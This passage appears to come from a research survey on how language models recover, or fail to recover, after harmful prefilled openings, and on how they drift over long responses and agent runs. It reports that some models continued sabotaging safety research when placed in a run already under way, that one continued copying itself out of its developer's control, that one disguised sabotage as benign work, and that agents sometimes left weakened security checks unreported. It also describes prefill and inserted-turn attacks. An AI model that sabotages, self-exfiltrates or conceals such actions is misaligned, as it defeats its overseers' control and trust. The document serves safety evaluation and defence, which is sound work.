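Keyword matching takes little compute, is easy to reproduce, and will catch most standard refusals over 50 tokens. It misses models that recover without using the keywords, such as by steering towards safe information, and it misses anything after the 50th token. It can also count refusals that don't last, since base models sometimes apologised and then still wrote harmful answers.

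These problems are worse for reasoning models, which may generate hundreds of tokens of reasoning about a request before declining it. A 50-token window would count most of those refusals as failures.

A judge model can read the whole continuation and decide whether it is harmful, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. But a judge that also sees the supplied opening may mark the response as harmful because of text the tested model didn't write, and this bias would grow as the opening gets longer. The judge should therefore use the opening as context and rate only what the continuation adds. Human review of a sample of its decisions would also help, especially for responses that sound harmful but contain nothing usable.

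Results are hard to compare because the studies measure recovery differently. Qi and colleagues report how often the output was harmful, while Zhang and colleagues report how often the model refused, so a harmless but rambling continuation counts as a success in the first study and a failure in the second. The 43% rate of harmless outputs from Llama-2-7B-Chat at 40 tokens and the refusal rates below 10% at 25 tokens may therefore differ less than they appear to. Sorting each continuation into "turned back", "harmful" and "neither" would let readers calculate both measures.

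An average over requests also doesn't show the effect of repeated attempts. If a model turns back 90% of the time on a given request and opening, someone who samples ten continuations would get at least one harmful one about 65% of the time. To assess misuse, it therefore helps to sample several continuations per request and report how often all of them turn back, along with the average.

The test also needs harmless requests with supplied openings of the same length, because a model that gets confused by any long supplied opening and falls back on a refusal would score well on the harmful requests. If such a model refuses after 25% of harmful openings and 20% of harmless ones, at most five percentage points of its recovery rate would reflect sensitivity to harm.

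Zhang and colleagues included harmless benchmarks, but the models answered those without a supplied opening. Untreated Gemma-2-9B refused none of the maths and coding problems, 1.5% of the questions in two difficult knowledge tests, and 14.0% of XSTest, a set built around harmless requests that look harmful. These figures are a useful baseline for over-refusal, but they don't measure how often the model would abandon a harmless answer partway through, which is the error that corresponds to recovery.

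A reverse version of the test starts the response to a harmless request with a needless refusal. A model that recovers well should notice that nothing is wrong and help. When Peng and colleagues supplied flawed reasoning of this kind, models became more likely to refuse harmless requests, and flawed mathematical reasoning led them to more wrong answers, so the tendency to follow a bad start is not confined to safety. The reverse test is an especially useful control for a model with a high recovery rate, because it shows whether the model reassesses the request or has merely learned to refuse at any point in a response.

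### What Anthropic reports and what its interface allows

Anyone running a model with public weights can write the opening of its response, because they control the whole prefix. Users of a closed model can do this only if the interface allows it. Anthropic used to encourage the practice for ordinary purposes. In July 2025, its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for skipping introductions, keeping to a data format and staying in character during role-play.

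Some newer Claude models no longer accept prefilling. Anthropic's release notes state that Claude Opus 4.6, launched on 5 February 2026, does not support it, and that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, launched on 9 June 2026, return an error if a customer tries it. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 from its interface on 15 June 2026, so ordinary customers can no longer repeat the 2025 test in which that model fell below 25%, although researchers can apply for continued access.

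Removing the feature takes away the simplest way to impose an opening, which reduces risk for these models. It does not improve recovery if an unsafe opening arises some other way. It also prevents most outsiders from measuring recovery, so they have to rely on what the developer and its partners publish.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9 June 2026) separates two forms of prefilling. In partial-turn prefilling, the model completes an unfinished response, as in the depth tests above. The card calls this the more powerful technique and says it is not generally available to outside users for Opus 4.6 or any newer model. In full-turn prefilling, the tester inserts complete harmful responses earlier in the conversation, as though the model had written them, and the model then begins a new response. The published score covers only the full-turn form.

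In full-turn prefilling, the model writes the first tokens of a new response, where a shallowly aligned model is most likely to refuse. The new turn also automatically contains the marker that Zhang and colleagues inserted to restore refusals. A model could therefore score well on the full-turn test and still fail to recover in the middle of a response.

The scores come from a broad audit in which one model plays out simulated scenarios with the model being tested, and another rates the tested model's behaviour from 1 to 10. In June, Mythos 5 was about as susceptible as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and more susceptible than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Anthropic called Mythos 5 "somewhat more vulnerable" than other recent Claude models, and added that it more readily continued misaligned actions when the supplied text presented them as its own idea. Later that month, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet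 5 did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) ranks Mythos 5.1 as slightly more susceptible than Opus 5 and less susceptible than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. In some sessions, testers also supplied text for the model's private reasoning, which commercial users can't do. Including this was sensible because reasoning strongly steered the models that Peng and colleagues tested, but it makes the score a less direct measure of what customers could get the model to do.

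These comparisons show that newer models have not steadily improved, but they don't show how often any model recovers. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores are hard to interpret and are mainly useful for comparing models. Scores from the two cards are not directly comparable either, because the scenarios and the judging model changed between June and September. Recovery rates at a few depths, reported alongside the ordinary refusal rate, would be far more informative, and Anthropic could measure them internally without reopening the feature to customers.

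UK AISI does report rates for a related test on Claude models from the first half of 2026. It gave each model a record of work by an agent that had already begun to sabotage AI safety research, then checked whether the model carried on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and a preview version of Opus 4.7 in none. None of the models started sabotage unprompted, so a test without such a record would have shown no difference between them.

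These rates are much lower than those from the 2024 and 2025 depth tests, but the tasks are too different to conclude that recovery has improved by that much. An agent's record usually contains many separate steps, which may give the model more natural points to reconsider. In most cases where Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning also differed from what it presented to the user, and UK AISI says it often tried to pass the sabotage off as benign work. A judge that read only the visible output could have scored some of those cases as recoveries. The zero for Opus 4.7 also needs some caution, because its preview version was unusually likely to remark, without prompting, that it might be in a test.

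## Testing for drift in long responses and agent runs

A model can also drift when it writes the whole response itself. This is harder to test than drift after an imposed opening, because the tester has to wait for errors and then work out whether the model's earlier text caused them. The first tests used small language models that continued a passage, and two of these studies reached nearly opposite conclusions.

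### Two measurements of exposure bias

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, had the smallest version of GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia extracts. Each extract was 50 tokens long, and the passages ran to at most 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia stood in for the ideal writer. At each position, the researchers calculated the KL divergence between the ideal writer's predictions and GPT-2's. They averaged it once over prefixes of real text ($\bar D_{\text{real}}$) and once over prefixes that GPT-2 had written itself ($\bar D_{\text{own}}$). Their measure of exposure bias is

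$$\text{excess error} = \frac{\bar D_{\text{own}}}{\bar D_{\text{real}}} - 1$$

which would be zero if the model coped equally well with both kinds of prefix. It grew roughly in proportion to length, and it depended heavily on how the software picked each token:

| Method of picking tokens | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable token | 61% | 90% |
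| Beam search (keeps the five best partial texts) | 70% | 81% |
| Sampling from the model's probabilities | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling with the probabilities flattened (temperature 1.2) | 25% | 16% |
| Sampling from the 100 most probable tokens | 35% | 17% |
| Human text | – | 3% |

Arora and colleagues describe the growth in total error as near-quadratic. That matches the shape of the curve, since total error has a quadratic term if excess error grows in proportion to length, but the effect was modest. With ordinary sampling, total error was 1.39 times what it would have been without accumulation, while the theoretical worst case at this length is about 500 times. If the same trend continued to 10,000 tokens, total error would be between eight and nine times what it would be without accumulation, but the experiment doesn't show whether the trend continues that far.

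The study also supports the earlier warning about judging a model on held-out text. Across lengths, the standard loss on such text had a correlation of 0.9997 with GPT-2's error after real prefixes, but only 0.40 with its error after prefixes it had generated itself.

He and colleagues had calculated almost the same ratio and found an excess of at most 3%, with no upward trend. Both studies sampled from the model's probabilities, so the choice of sampling method doesn't explain the gap, but three other differences might.

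The most important difference between the experiments is probably the model used as the standard. He et al. trained a small model on text generated by a larger one, then used the larger one as the standard, so the small model was tested against the distribution it had learned to imitate. GPT-2 was trained on general web text but compared with a model specialized in Wikipedia text. Some of its excess error may therefore reflect a gradual move away from Wikipedia's style, which wouldn't ordinarily count as a mistake.

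The two studies also measured distance differently. If the ideal writer gives a token a probability of 10% and the model's probability for it falls from 1% to 0.01%, the KL divergence rises from about 0.14 to 0.60. Total variation distance, one of the two bounded measures that He and colleagues used, rises only from 0.09 to 0.10. A few severe failures can therefore dominate KL divergence while barely affecting total variation distance. Finally, the prefixes that He and colleagues used may have been too short to show the effect, even in their few checks at 80 and 100 words.

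Human ratings agreed with the smaller estimate. On a scale from 0 to 5, people rated the quality of text 3.74 after 20-word real prefixes and 3.72 after the model's own prefixes. He and colleagues also tested recovery from shuffled prefixes by letting the model write for a while before scoring its text. The more it wrote, the less the shuffling affected its score. They suggest that this ability to recover offsets exposure bias, and that a model's ordinary errors leave it within its "comfort zone".

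### When past errors cause new ones

Both studies tested whether text stays fluent, but most current uses demand more than fluency. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a task with a single right answer at every step. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. On every turn, the model had to look up the number for one word and add it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so one mistake didn't make every later turn count as wrong.

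Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But for the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B answering without reasoning, the chance of a run with no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They kept the length of the history and the difficulty of the turn the same. Any loss of accuracy with an error-free history must therefore come from length, and any further loss as the share of errors rises must come from the errors. They found both effects. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after 100 turns, so scale had largely solved the problem of length. But these models still became less accurate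 as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

This undermines the two-state model's assumption of a constant error rate, because the chance of a new error depends on how many errors came before.

In thinking mode, however, Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 regardless of how many of their past answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, so they may have avoided the influence of the errors without noticing them. Ignoring earlier answers works when the task can be redone from the original inputs, but an agent that has deleted a file or sent an email can't start again so easily. Asking models to check their previous answers worked less well. It helped Gemma models early on, but the extra text filled their context window, and the Qwen models sometimes made new arithmetic errors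 while checking.

Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that it appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). They based these estimates on other researchers' notes on the failures and did not compare the failures with successful runs. An agent that repeats a mistake may be copying its earlier output or may be unable to do the task, and only the controlled experiment can distinguish between these explanations.

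### Correcting oneself and correcting others

The rewritten answers in that experiment were always in the model's own turns. Tsui's experiments suggest that this placement matters, because models corrected errors in a user's message far more often than identical errors in their own text. The gap extended beyond small open models. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, and it averaged 62.8% on logic and object-tracking problems.

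Tsui traced part of the gap to the models' internal activations. In two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, he recorded the activations at the last token of the error and averaged the difference between errors in the model's own output and errors in the user's message. Subtracting this difference while a model processed its own error made it correct more errors, while subtracting a random direction of the same size generally had little effect. So whether a model represents a statement as its own or the user's helps determine whether it corrects the statement. Adding the word "Wait" greatly increased correction but barely changed the activations in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

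Qwen3 models can run with or without thinking on the same weights, so comparing the two modes is a useful test of what reasoning adds. After an error in its own response, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time without thinking, 79.3% with "Wait" added and 89.4% with thinking. The model had the same knowledge in each case, so how often it recovered depended on how it was run.

Training on reasoning doesn't always close the gap. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, corrected its own errors as well as the user's on the dataset of realistic mathematical mistakes. On the trivial questions, it corrected 91% of the user's errors but only 46% of its own, possibly because easy questions prompt little reasoning and so give the model few chances to reconsider.

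These results seem to conflict with those of Peng and colleagues, who found that flawed reasoning from another model led reasoning models astray. The location of the error may explain the difference. Fresh reasoning can protect a model from a mistake in an earlier answer, but it protects less well when the mistake is in the reasoning itself.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, provide evidence on the second case. They collected questions of taste, such as whether to knit a scarf or fold origami, and kept those that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings. They then started the model's response with reasoning that favoured the other option and stopped it mid-sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice about 49% of the time. (Its interface did not accept text in the private reasoning, so the researchers put the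 passage in the visible response and marked it as thinking.)

On questions about ethics and the model's own conduct, such as whether it would put gaining power first, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual answer about 87% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 30% to 66%. This is some of the most direct evidence that models recover more readily when their values are at stake. However, the questions were short and had two possible answers, and the researchers supplied the bad reasoning. The results don't show how often a model would reach such reasoning on its own during a long task, or whether it would recover there.

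### Starting an agent partway through a bad run

Serious misbehaviour is usually too rare in ordinary use for testers to study what follows it, so they start the model partway through a run that has already gone wrong and present the earlier steps as the model's own. UK AISI did this in its sabotage test.

Wang and colleagues describe an early result of this kind from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Once Opus 4 believed it had begun copying itself out of Anthropic's control, it generally continued. Anthropic interpreted this as too much deference to a user, in this case an earlier instance of the model. If that is right, an agent's habit of finishing what it started also makes it finish tasks it should have abandoned.

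Wang and colleagues built a larger test from 500 synthetic records of agents taking harmful actions, such as sabotaging research or accessing data without permission. One model wrote the records and another checked whether they looked realistic. The researchers cut each record just before a randomly chosen harmful message in its last quarter and had the tested model write one response. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the response continued the misbehaviour and whether it acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong.

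GPT-5.2 avoided continuing in about 94% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76%, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in 58%. Release date predicted the result better than size did. These models are no longer current, and UK AISI found lower rates in newer Claude models, though on different tasks.

Recovery involves acknowledging the misbehaviour as well as stopping it. Haiku 4.5 acknowledged the earlier misbehaviour in about 38% of cases, and in more than half of all cases it stopped without mentioning what had happened. Opus 4.5 had the highest acknowledgement rate, at about 48%, and most models were below 10%. If an agent weakens a security check and then returns to its assigned task without saying so, the weakness stays in place and nobody knows to look for it.

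The test also covers only one response. A model that behaves well on the next step could resume the harmful plan two steps later. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) proposes *continuation audits*, which follow the model for longer. They cut a record of real coding work partway through and continue from there, with another model playing the user and steering the session towards a situation that might tempt the agent to overstep. The judge reads the whole record but counts only violations after the cut. Real records avoid the artificial feel of synthetic ones. However, a language model picks the cut it ranks best for leading into the scenario, so the resulting rates describe moments that favour misbehaviour, not a typical point in a coding session.

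The LessWrong post *towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* states that frontier AI companies rarely include such rates in their risk reports, and argues that one misaligned model could leave behind work that draws other models into the same behaviour. Published comparisons suggest that susceptibility needs its own test. Claude Sonnet 5 regressed slightly with inserted text, but improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most alignment measures, which Anthropic says include misuse and risky behaviour that the model starts itself.

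### Whether the model knows that the text is not its own

A model might abandon a harmful run because it notices that someone else wrote the earlier messages. The test would then overstate how well the model recovers from its own misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues asked Opus 4.5, after it had responded, whether it had written those messages, and it correctly said no in 88% of cases. That figure has no baseline, because the researchers had no harmful records that Opus 4.5 had really written. A model might deny any misbehaviour when asked, including its own.

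On the questions of taste, which do allow a baseline, Opus 4.5 never disowned an untouched response. It identified tampering in 34% of cases with inserted reasoning, 35% with an inserted start to the answer and 9% with an inserted earlier turn. When the inserted text imitated samples of the model's own writing, these rates fell to 6%, 0% and 0%. The model also returned to its usual choice less often, but that rate fell by less.

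On the questions about ethics and conduct, Opus 4.5 recovered far more often than on the questions of taste, yet it was hardly better than chance at telling inserted reasoning from its own. It tended to dismiss the inserted position as a leading question or as its own mistake. Recognising the tampering therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the recovery, at least on short questions. This may not hold for agent runs, where the longer record contains more clues to tampering.

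Some of those clues come from the testing software. Wang and colleagues found that theirs had added hidden tags to some saved messages. The transcript viewer didn't show the tags, but the model received them, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a reason for disowning the messages. Testers should therefore inspect the exact text sent to the model.

The best way around the problem is to use runs the model actually produced. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) does this for a model playing a game. The researchers replay a recorded run up to a chosen point, restore the board and the conversation, and sample ten continuations with a proposed fix and ten without. The continuations without the fix measure unaided recovery. Ten per group is enough to detect only large effects. If three succeeded without the fix and seven with it, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time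 (Fisher's exact test).

### Scoring a long run by position

If a model drifts often enough to observe, the tester can measure the drift directly. The tester first divides each run into segments, such as agent steps or blocks of 200 tokens, and scores every segment against the same standard. Averaging the scores at each position across runs then shows how they change over the course of a run.

The method works for any generated sequence. Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading*, applied it to a model that simulates stock-market messages. The model's divergence from real data grew 3.1-fold over 500 messages before further training and 2.3-fold after it. Growth factors should be reported with the actual levels of divergence, because a model can have a lower growth factor just because it did worse at the start.

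*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour towards users, extends conversations beyond the first response with a simulated user and scores the later turns. Violations continued to appear in these turns, and the paper concludes that its first-turn rates are lower bounds on what users will encounter in longer conversations. This would be true even without drift, because longer conversations give a model more chances to break a rule. If each response independently has a 10% chance of containing a violation, about 41% of five-turn conversations will contain at least one. Evidence of drift would be a rise in the violation rate per turn.

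Even a rising rate may only mean that the work gets harder, since the last steps of a programming task, for example, often involve fixing problems left over from earlier ones. A fixed probe avoids this problem. The tester copies the run at several points, adds the same short question or request to each copy, scores the response and discards the copy so that the probe doesn't affect the rest of the run. The probe might be a calculation to test accuracy or, to test safety, a request that the model reliably declines in a new conversation, along with a harmless one to detect over-refusal.

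Evaluators should run the probe in a new conversation, after a clean history and after the model's actual history, with both histories the same length. Suppose the model handles the probe correctly 98% of the time in new conversations, 95% after a clean history and 85% after its actual history. Length then accounts for three percentage points of the loss and the content of the actual history for ten. The clean history should come from the same model, for example a second attempt at the same task that went well. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of errors with the effect of unfamiliar writing.

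### Estimating the rates of leaving and returning

A profile by position can't distinguish many short lapses from a few lasting ones, so the tester labels each segment as on or off track and counts the changes. The leaving rate is the share of on-track segments followed by an off-track one, and the returning rate is the share of off-track segments followed by an on-track one.

Suppose 200 runs of 50 steps each contain 9,800 pairs of neighbouring steps. The first step is on track in 9,220 of these pairs, and the second step is off track in 46 of those. The first step is off track in the other 580 pairs, and the second step is back on track in 29 of those. The model therefore goes off track at a rate of 0.5% per step and returns at a rate of 5% per step, so a lapse lasts 20 steps on average.

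These estimates are very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If it wrongly marks 1% of on-track steps as off track, it adds about 92 false lapses, twice the number of real ones, and nearly all of them appear to end at the next step. The apparent leaving rate triples to about 1.5%, and the apparent returning rate rises from 5% to about 18%. A noisy judge makes a model look more error-prone than it is, and much better at recovering. Having people review every apparent change of state would remove most of this error, and it is practical because only a few hundred steps are involved.

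The tester should also calculate the returning rate separately for lapses that have just begun and for those that have lasted many steps. If past errors cause new ones, the rate should fall as a lapse goes on, and a single average would overstate it for long lapses. The rate could also fall simply because easily corrected lapses end early and leave the difficult ones. Replaying a run from an early and a late point in the same lapse helps distinguish these two causes.

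Recovery can also be easy to miss. When Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice in the questions of taste, about 40% of the responses included a stretch where it gave its normal answer without acknowledging the change. Only about 5% contained an abrupt break such as "wait". Keyword matching, already unreliable for detecting refusals, would miss most of these recoveries.

Very little of this work covers values or safety. The experiments that track errors over many steps measure fluency or arithmetic, and the tests of harmful agent runs mostly begin with text that the model didn't write. It is therefore unclear whether a model that starts a long task honestly and within its instructions becomes less likely to stay that way after hundreds of its own steps. Self-conditioning is a reason to suspect that small violations make later ones more likely, but the higher recovery rates on ethics questions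 are evidence against this. A developer could test this with existing methods by placing safety probes throughout long runs and reporting the results by position.

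## Training a model on examples of recovery

Developers can train a model to recover partway through a response by writing examples of it doing so, since ordinary training data contain almost none. An aligned model writes too few harmful prefixes for DAgger to collect, so developers have to supply both the prefix and the correction. Training on these examples works well for prefixes similar to them, but less reliably for longer or different ones.

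### Refusals that start in the middle of a harmful response

Qi and colleagues used 256 triplets, each consisting of a harmful request $x$, a harmful response $h$ and a refusal $r$. In half of the training examples, the refusal directly follows the request. In the other half, the first $k$ tokens of the harmful response come after the request, with $k$ chosen uniformly at random from 1 to 100. The refusal then begins immediately, even if the harmful response was cut off mid-sentence.

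The loss combines these examples with ordinary instructions:

$$0.2\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + 0.8\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The first term covers only the tokens of the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful text before it. In the second term, $x'$ is a harmless instruction from the public Alpaca dataset, and $y'$ is the answer the model gave before this training. Training on these answers keeps the model close to its old behaviour on harmless requests. The model also learns when not to stop, since every prefix of a harmless answer is an example of text it should continue.

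The alignment pipeline for Llama-2-7B-Chat is not public, so Qi and colleagues applied this training to the finished model. The harmful-continuation rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% after a 5-token opening and from 57.0% to 4.5% after a 40-token opening. The training also reduced harmful responses when the testers did not impose an opening, from 36.5% to 18.4% when the request included a string of characters optimised to defeat refusals, and from 54.9% to 11.3% when the testers varied the sampling settings. Both attacks make a compliant opening more likely, but a model that can recover may still refuse after one.

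Training on more refusals doesn't have this effect if the refusals lack harmful prefixes. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on refusals that directly followed the request, and it still produced harmful continuations after 75.3% of 25-token openings. When they put harmful prefixes before the refusals, the rate was 3.8%.

Training on recovery examples appears to make the model only slightly less useful. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older reference model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so each rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points and the drop could be chance. Later fine-tuning on harmless data reduced the trained model's safety less than the original model's. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the trained model's safety.

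### Past the trained depth

Qi and colleagues tested openings of up to 40 tokens, well within the range they had trained on. Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma-2-9B and tested it on openings of 500 harmful tokens. The trained model refused within the next 50 tokens in 47.0% to 61.3% of cases, depending on the set of requests, while the untreated model refused in at most 1.3%. Over-refusal did not increase noticeably, and on XSTest the trained model refused 12.8% of harmless requests, down from 14.0% before training.

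Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that this kind of training "merely pushes the failure point deeper" somewhat understates the result. If the Gemma version was trained on the original range of 1 to 100 tokens, it learned more than a rule about early positions, because it still recovered about half the time at five times the greatest trained depth. But that rate is too low to prevent misuse. If a model recovers half the time, someone who samples four continuations would get at least one without a refusal about 94% of the time.

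Lyu and colleagues found a sharper decline in recovery when every harmful prefix in training was exactly 50 tokens long. Their Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model continued the harmful response after 4.2% of 50-token prefixes, 20.6% of 75-token prefixes and 29.0% of 100-token prefixes. A single fixed length probably makes it easier for the model to learn the position instead of the content. Varying the length, as Qi and colleagues did, should help.

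Training on much longer prefixes is an obvious next step, and computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle. One pass over 128 examples with prefixes averaging 2,500 tokens would involve only 320,000 tokens of harmful text. Obtaining the text is harder, which is why Zhang and colleagues took theirs from a deliberately misaligned model.

### A penalty for failing to turn back

Young gives a theoretical account of how such training could work and why its effect might fade with depth. The proposed objective adds a recovery penalty to expected harm and the usual KL penalty:

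$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\big(1-P(\text{recovery token}\mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $Q$ is a collection of harmful prefixes chosen by the developer, and a recovery token is one that typically begins a refusal, such as "Sorry". The weight $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the factor $\gamma \le 1$ discounts later positions. Unlike expected harm, this penalty still produces a gradient after the harm horizon, because it depends directly on whether the model recovers.

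Past the harm horizon, the best solution has a simple form. If the base model turns back with probability $p_0$ at some position, the optimal probability $p$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + b, \qquad b = \mu\gamma^{t-1}$$

The penalty therefore adds $b$ to the log-odds of turning back. A base chance of 0.1% has log-odds of about −6.91. Adding $b = 7$ raises the log-odds to 0.09, a probability of about 52%. If the penalty starts at 7 but is multiplied by 0.99 at each token, $b$ is about 2.59 at position 100. The log-odds are then −4.32, and the chance of turning back is about 1.3%.

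That is a large drop, but a 1.3% chance per token is still useful. Although the discount keeps shrinking the penalty, the model would turn back within the next 50 tokens about a third of the time, compared with 5% for the base model. By position 500, $b$ is below 0.05 and the training has almost no effect.

Setting $\gamma = 1$ removes this limit but moves the model further from the base model. With $b = 7$, the KL divergence after a harmful prefix is then about 2.9 at every position, compared with about 0.02 at position 100 with the discount. For this reason, Young expects deeper alignment to reduce fluency or knowledge somewhat. The loss may be smaller in practice. Young's solution weights a harmful prefix equally in the KL penalty and the recovery penalty, but ordinary RLHF averages the KL penalty over text the model generates. Harmful prefixes are rare in that text, so even large changes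 after them add little to the penalty.

The penalty would be difficult to train with directly. Its gradient with respect to the log-odds has size $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.001 when the chance of turning back is 0.1%. The log loss in Qi and colleagues' recipe gives $1-p$, or about 0.999, so a model learns a rare behaviour far more quickly with it. The penalty also counts only a single token. Young lists "I" as a possible recovery token, and a model could lower its penalty by writing "I" and then continuing with a harmful sentence. Training on whole refusals avoids this problem.

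### Searching for the hardest starting point

Harmful text can also appear after a response has begun well. Lyu and colleagues tested this by placing a harmful passage partway through a refusal and letting the model continue. Models trained to recover only from harmful openings often continued the harmful passage, so the researchers developed a training method that searches for the states from which the current model is least likely to recover.

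For each triplet, they take the first 50 tokens of the harmful response and try them at 32 random positions in the refusal. They score each of the resulting states by

$$\Phi = H - R$$

where $H$ is the average log-probability of the next harmful tokens and $R$ is the average log-probability of the most likely of four short refusals. The state with the highest score is the one where the model most strongly favours continuing. The model then trains on writing the refusal from that state, alongside ordinary instructions. The table gives harmful-continuation rates in per cent for this method and for training on fixed 50-token openings.

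| Model | Training | 50-token opening | 100-token opening | 50 tokens within a refusal | 100 tokens within a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Fixed openings | 9.0 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 34.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Worst case | 11.0 | 21.2 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Fixed openings | 4.2 | 29.0 | 23.7 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Worst case | 4.2 | 23.1 | 2.5 | 10.4 |
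| Gemma-2-9B | Fixed openings | 13.5 | 22.6 | 17.0 | 24.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Worst case | 18.1 | 29.2 | 2.1 | 6.6 |

Worst-case training made the models much better at recovering from a harmful passage within a refusal, but long harmful openings remained a problem. With both methods, the models failed to recover much more often when the opening was 100 tokens long than when it was 50, and on Gemma the worst-case method did worse than the other at both lengths.

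Recovering partway through a refusal may also be easier than recovering from an unsafe opening, because the model can copy or resume the refusal it has already begun. "Worst case" here means the worst of 32 positions for one passage, so a different passage could be harder to recover from.

The search increases the compute needed for training. Scoring one harmful continuation and four refusals from each of 32 states takes 160 short calculations per example. That is practical for a few hundred triplets, but would take a lot of compute for a large training set.

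### Suppressing harmful text without showing a refusal

Bach and colleagues use a different approach, which they call targeted completion. They use 330 harmful requests with harmful responses, but no refusals that follow harmful prefixes. At each position, they find the 100 tokens whose scores in the base model most exceed their scores in the aligned model. They then add the square of the trained model's score for each of these tokens to the loss. This pulls the scores towards zero, which makes a token with a high score less likely but could make one with a negative score more likely.

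The model also learns to imitate a teacher whose score for each token is 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's. This extends the change that alignment made by a fifth. For these examples, Bach and colleagues use mathematics problems, which help to preserve ordinary ability.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, targeted completion reduced the rate of harmful continuation after an imposed opening from 23.0% to 0.5%. Qi and colleagues' recipe reduced it to 0.8% in the same test, so there is little reason to prefer the more complicated method on this model. Newer models remained more vulnerable after targeted completion. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the rate fell from 90.1% to 14.8%, for Qwen3-8B from 96.1% to 16.4%, and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 85.9% to 44.3%.

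Bach and colleagues also suggest that their training unlocked deliberate reasoning about safety, because the number of safe Qwen3 responses with such reasoning rose from 9 to 196 out of 384. But the number of safe responses without it rose by almost the same factor, from 6 to 125.

Scores on five general benchmarks changed by at most 1.2 points. In all five, the model chooses between given answers, so they wouldn't reveal over-refusal. The method needs both the base model and the aligned one, so developers who have only the finished model can't use it. Bach and colleagues did not vary the length of the openings, so it is unclear how far into a response the gains last.

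*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (May 2026) also trains without recovery examples. It uses ordinary DPO pairs of safe and unsafe responses but orders them by difficulty. To measure difficulty, the researchers have the unaligned model answer each prompt. A pair counts as easy if that answer is closer in meaning to the safe response than to the unsafe one. They divide the pairs into three stages of increasing difficulty and introduce the harder pairs gradually within each stage.

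After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference. A pair of responses has less effect on DPO training as the gap between their log-probabilities grows relative to the reference. With the paper's setting of $\beta = 0.1$, the weight on a pair starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.007 once the gap has grown by 50. A new reference resets the gap to zero and the weight to 0.5, so the model can move much further from where it started.

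Mean suppression at positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0, and the average rate of harmful continuation after an imposed opening, across three models, fell from 45% with standard DPO to 23%. Both parts of the method contributed. On Qwen3-8B, the rate was 60.0% with standard DPO, 44.6% with gradual ordering alone, 43.0% with new references alone, and 23.5% with both.

The method uses as many training steps as standard DPO on two of the models and fewer on the third, where longer training had begun to degrade response quality. General benchmark scores changed by about 3 points at most, and over-refusal on XSTest stayed near zero. The suppression measurements stop at position 128, so they don't cover responses of thousands of tokens.

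The remaining 23% is far above the 4.5% that Qi and colleagues reached, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Qi and colleagues started from a model with full safety training, while the curriculum researchers started from versions whose safety training had been removed. A developer could also use the curriculum first and then train on recovery examples.

### Safety verdicts in the pretraining text

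All of these methods change a model after pretraining. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used pretraining itself to teach a model to stop unsafe responses. They split pretraining documents into segments of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to add a verdict after each one, stating whether it was safe. After an unsafe verdict, they also inserted a marker that ends the text. The model learns to write these verdicts along with the rest of the text, so it can judge its own responses at regular intervals and stop when one becomes unsafe.

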